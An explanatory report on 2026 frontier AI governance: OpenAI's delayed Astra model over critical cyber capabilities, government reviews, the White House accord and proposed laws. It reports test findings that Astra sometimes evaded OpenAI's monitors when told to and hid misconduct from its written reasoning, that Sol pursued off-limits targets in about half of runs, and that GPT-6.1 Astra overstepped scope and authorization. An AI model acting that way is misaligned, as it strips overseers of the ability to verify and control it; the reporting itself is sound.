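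On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its next model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on recent tests and expert assessments. It slowed the model's development and postponed any release until it had suitable safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required.

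A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the Astra delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This supports OpenAI's account that the decision was its own. In June, by contrast, OpenAI had publicly attributed the limit on GPT-5.6 to the government.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from the public in April for much the same reason, so the claim is more defensible if it refers to slowing a model's development as well as its release.

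By 1 September OpenAI had settled on the Critical rating. In OpenAI's June tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had never completed a full exploit against a current browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that in expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that let it run commands on the computer itself after a well-protected browser opened a web page. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

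Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but its training data might have included information about the older flaws in that test. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. These results are for a version with fewer restrictions than the one ordinary customers receive.

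The delay had more than one cause. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, although Astra had taken no part in the attack. It used the pause to better isolate its training computers and expand monitoring. It also held back some larger training runs for later versions until it had set higher security standards, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

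Astra improved on the two problems that had worried testers most about Sol, jailbreaks and agents overstepping their bounds. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting but off-limits targets in the surrounding systems. Without the usual safeguards, Sol went after these targets in 56% of runs according to the post of 1 September, and in 48% according to the launch post two days later. Astra's rate was 0% in both posts.

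OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to reveal misconduct there. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This makes its good behaviour in other tests somewhat harder to verify, but OpenAI found no sign that the model hid coded messages in its reasoning.

### Who got Astra first

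OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. It did not publish how many organisations were in this first group. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for widening access to its most capable models, particularly for defensive security work. Paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers were to receive the model "in the coming days" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

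As in the GPT-5.6 preview, selected organisations got the new flagship, Astra, before everyone else. But OpenAI planned a wait of days instead of "weeks", and relied more on restricting what the model would do. Astra helped its first users review code and fix flaws, but refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real.

OpenAI first limited more advanced security work to a small group of testers, and other defenders were to get access later through a tier called Daybreak Blue. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) noted that these limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to secure their systems, a drawback OpenAI had also complained about in June. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security.

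Restricting abilities in this way confines the burden more closely to dangerous uses. A lawyer or designer does not have to wait for Astra just because it can write browser exploits. However, this method depends on the safeguards working, while a short customer list limits exposure even if they fail.

### What the government did with Astra

In an interview published on launch day, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. He called the review a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He said that working closely with government safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved.

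*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters the government had asked for no changes. After GPT-5.6, Altman had spoken of "many changes" during the talks. OpenAI may have been better prepared this time, because it had spent weeks on stronger safeguards and had learned in June what officials wanted. Officials may also have asked for less. Only OpenAI has described the outcome, and neither side has published the government's findings.

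The length of the review is also unclear. A full 30-day review ending on launch day would have begun on 4 August, the day of the White House meeting and three days before OpenAI disclosed its concerns about Astra. OpenAI was still strengthening the safeguards after 4 August, so officials either saw a less finished version first or had less than 30 days with a nearly final one.

| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
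|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the limit | The US government | OpenAI chose it, according to public accounts |
| OpenAI's cyber rating | High | Critical |
| Who got in first | About 20 trusted partners | Selected organisations in Daybreak Access, number not public |
| Government's part in choosing them | Approved customers one by one, according to Altman's memo | Not public |
| How long the public waited after the launch or announcement | 13 days | "Coming days", according to OpenAI's plan |
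| Delay before that | No comparable delay announced | OpenAI disclosed a slowdown 27 days before launch |
| Government review | Took place before the framework existed | Took place voluntarily, with the framework complete |
| Changes during the review | "Many", according to Altman | None requested, according to Brockman |

The planned limit on customers was thus shorter for the more dangerous model, probably largely because OpenAI waited before the launch, when it could still alter the model. The comparison also suggests that the June preview lasted as long as it did partly because there was no procedure, as OpenAI had argued at the time. But with only two cases, and different safeguards in each, we can't separate the effect of the framework from that of OpenAI's own preparations.

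### A withheld model and a White House accord

On September 28, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement quoted by Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI was worried that the model might act without permission, whereas the government's concern in June was what malicious customers might do with a model.

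The next day, President Trump hosted the heads of major AI companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. The staff responsible for these controls would have enough authority to stop the models from hacking into systems. The companies also accepted independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress reports on the controls.

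These promises cover parts of a company's work that a review shortly before launch may miss, such as internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented it as "a start".

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) welcomed the accord in many respects as a path towards self-regulation, but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londoño, a Cato Institute analyst, had warned in June that officials might use the executive order against companies they disliked. Audits arranged by the companies give officials less opportunity to do so. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, by contrast, told NPR that only legal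 liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

### Proposals for binding rules

Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Duball described Congress as at an impasse. Altman told Axios in September that he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after he first testified in 2023. He thought Congress had not done so because the technology moved too fast for lawmakers to know what to regulate.

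In its June blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI had argued for a larger federal role because the government has resources no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in weapons and cyber defence, and secure computing facilities. It also wanted decisions about frontier AI to go through democratic processes. A secret framework lets officials use those resources but leaves the public with little say in how they do so.

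In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger government powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His proposed law would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. It would also let the government block training runs it considered too risky, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause in AI development.

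Unlike the GPT-5.6 request, Amodei's proposed law would give officials an explicit legal power to intervene, which they could use before a model was finished. Its waiting period would also limit how a company used its models internally.

David Sacks, who had fought to keep the June order weak, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. The objection has some force, because a large laboratory can pay evaluators and wait months more easily than a start-up can. But the voluntary framework carries the same risk, since the largest companies helped to draft it and smaller ones have largely not seen it. A published law would at least let competitors read the rules and challenge their use in court.

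### The November models

The next major launches give little evidence of whether the framework had become routine. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos.

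It is unclear how the government reviewed either model. Officials probably reviewed them before release if Anthropic judged that they were covered by its June promise to let the government test major advances relevant to national security.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, the same day it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Both have the Critical cyber rating, and Astra also reached High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). No GPT-5.6 model had reached either level. The government's role in reviewing the two models is as unclear as it is for Anthropic's models.

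More is public about private testing than about the US government's. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that its testers got access on 26 October, 22 days before the launch. With OpenAI's outer biological safeguards switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. Outsiders can therefore see how this problem was found and fixed, but they cannot do the same for anything the government may have found.

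It is also unclear whether the government tested Google's Gemini 4. Some testing is plausible, since Google had a testing agreement with CAISI, commented on the draft framework and had shared 3.5 Flash Cyber before release.

The standard for a public launch changed quickly. In June the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 flagship, which was rated below Critical. Less than five months later, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Sol, which was rated Critical, through ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as an efficient model for everyday work. Stronger safeguards may justify the difference, but the government has not explained what it now considers safe enough.

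### Did the government make another request?

There seems to be no public report that the government made another request like the one for GPT-5.6 in September or later. Accounts of Astra's launch mention a voluntary review but no government demand for a limited preview, and reports on GPT-6.1 Astra attribute the decision to hold it back to OpenAI. The September events are easy to confuse with those of June because OpenAI again gave a new model to selected organisations first, then held another back.

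The lack of reports does not rule out a private request. The June request was leaked to the press a day or two before OpenAI confirmed it. Under the framework, companies and officials can now discuss such requests confidentially, and a company that agrees to a limit early could present it as an ordinary part of its launch plan.

The government continued to review lists of early users. In the index of records withheld from Protect Democracy, the messages about "cleared" partners run until 17 September. Astra launched two weeks earlier, though the index includes no model names. Officials may therefore have influenced the choice of Astra's first users, but neither OpenAI nor the White House has mentioned this.

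In June, Semafor said the request to OpenAI cemented the administration's shift towards intervention in AI. Events in the following months only partly support that. Officials kept reviewing models and early users, but OpenAI itself imposed the most visible restrictions.
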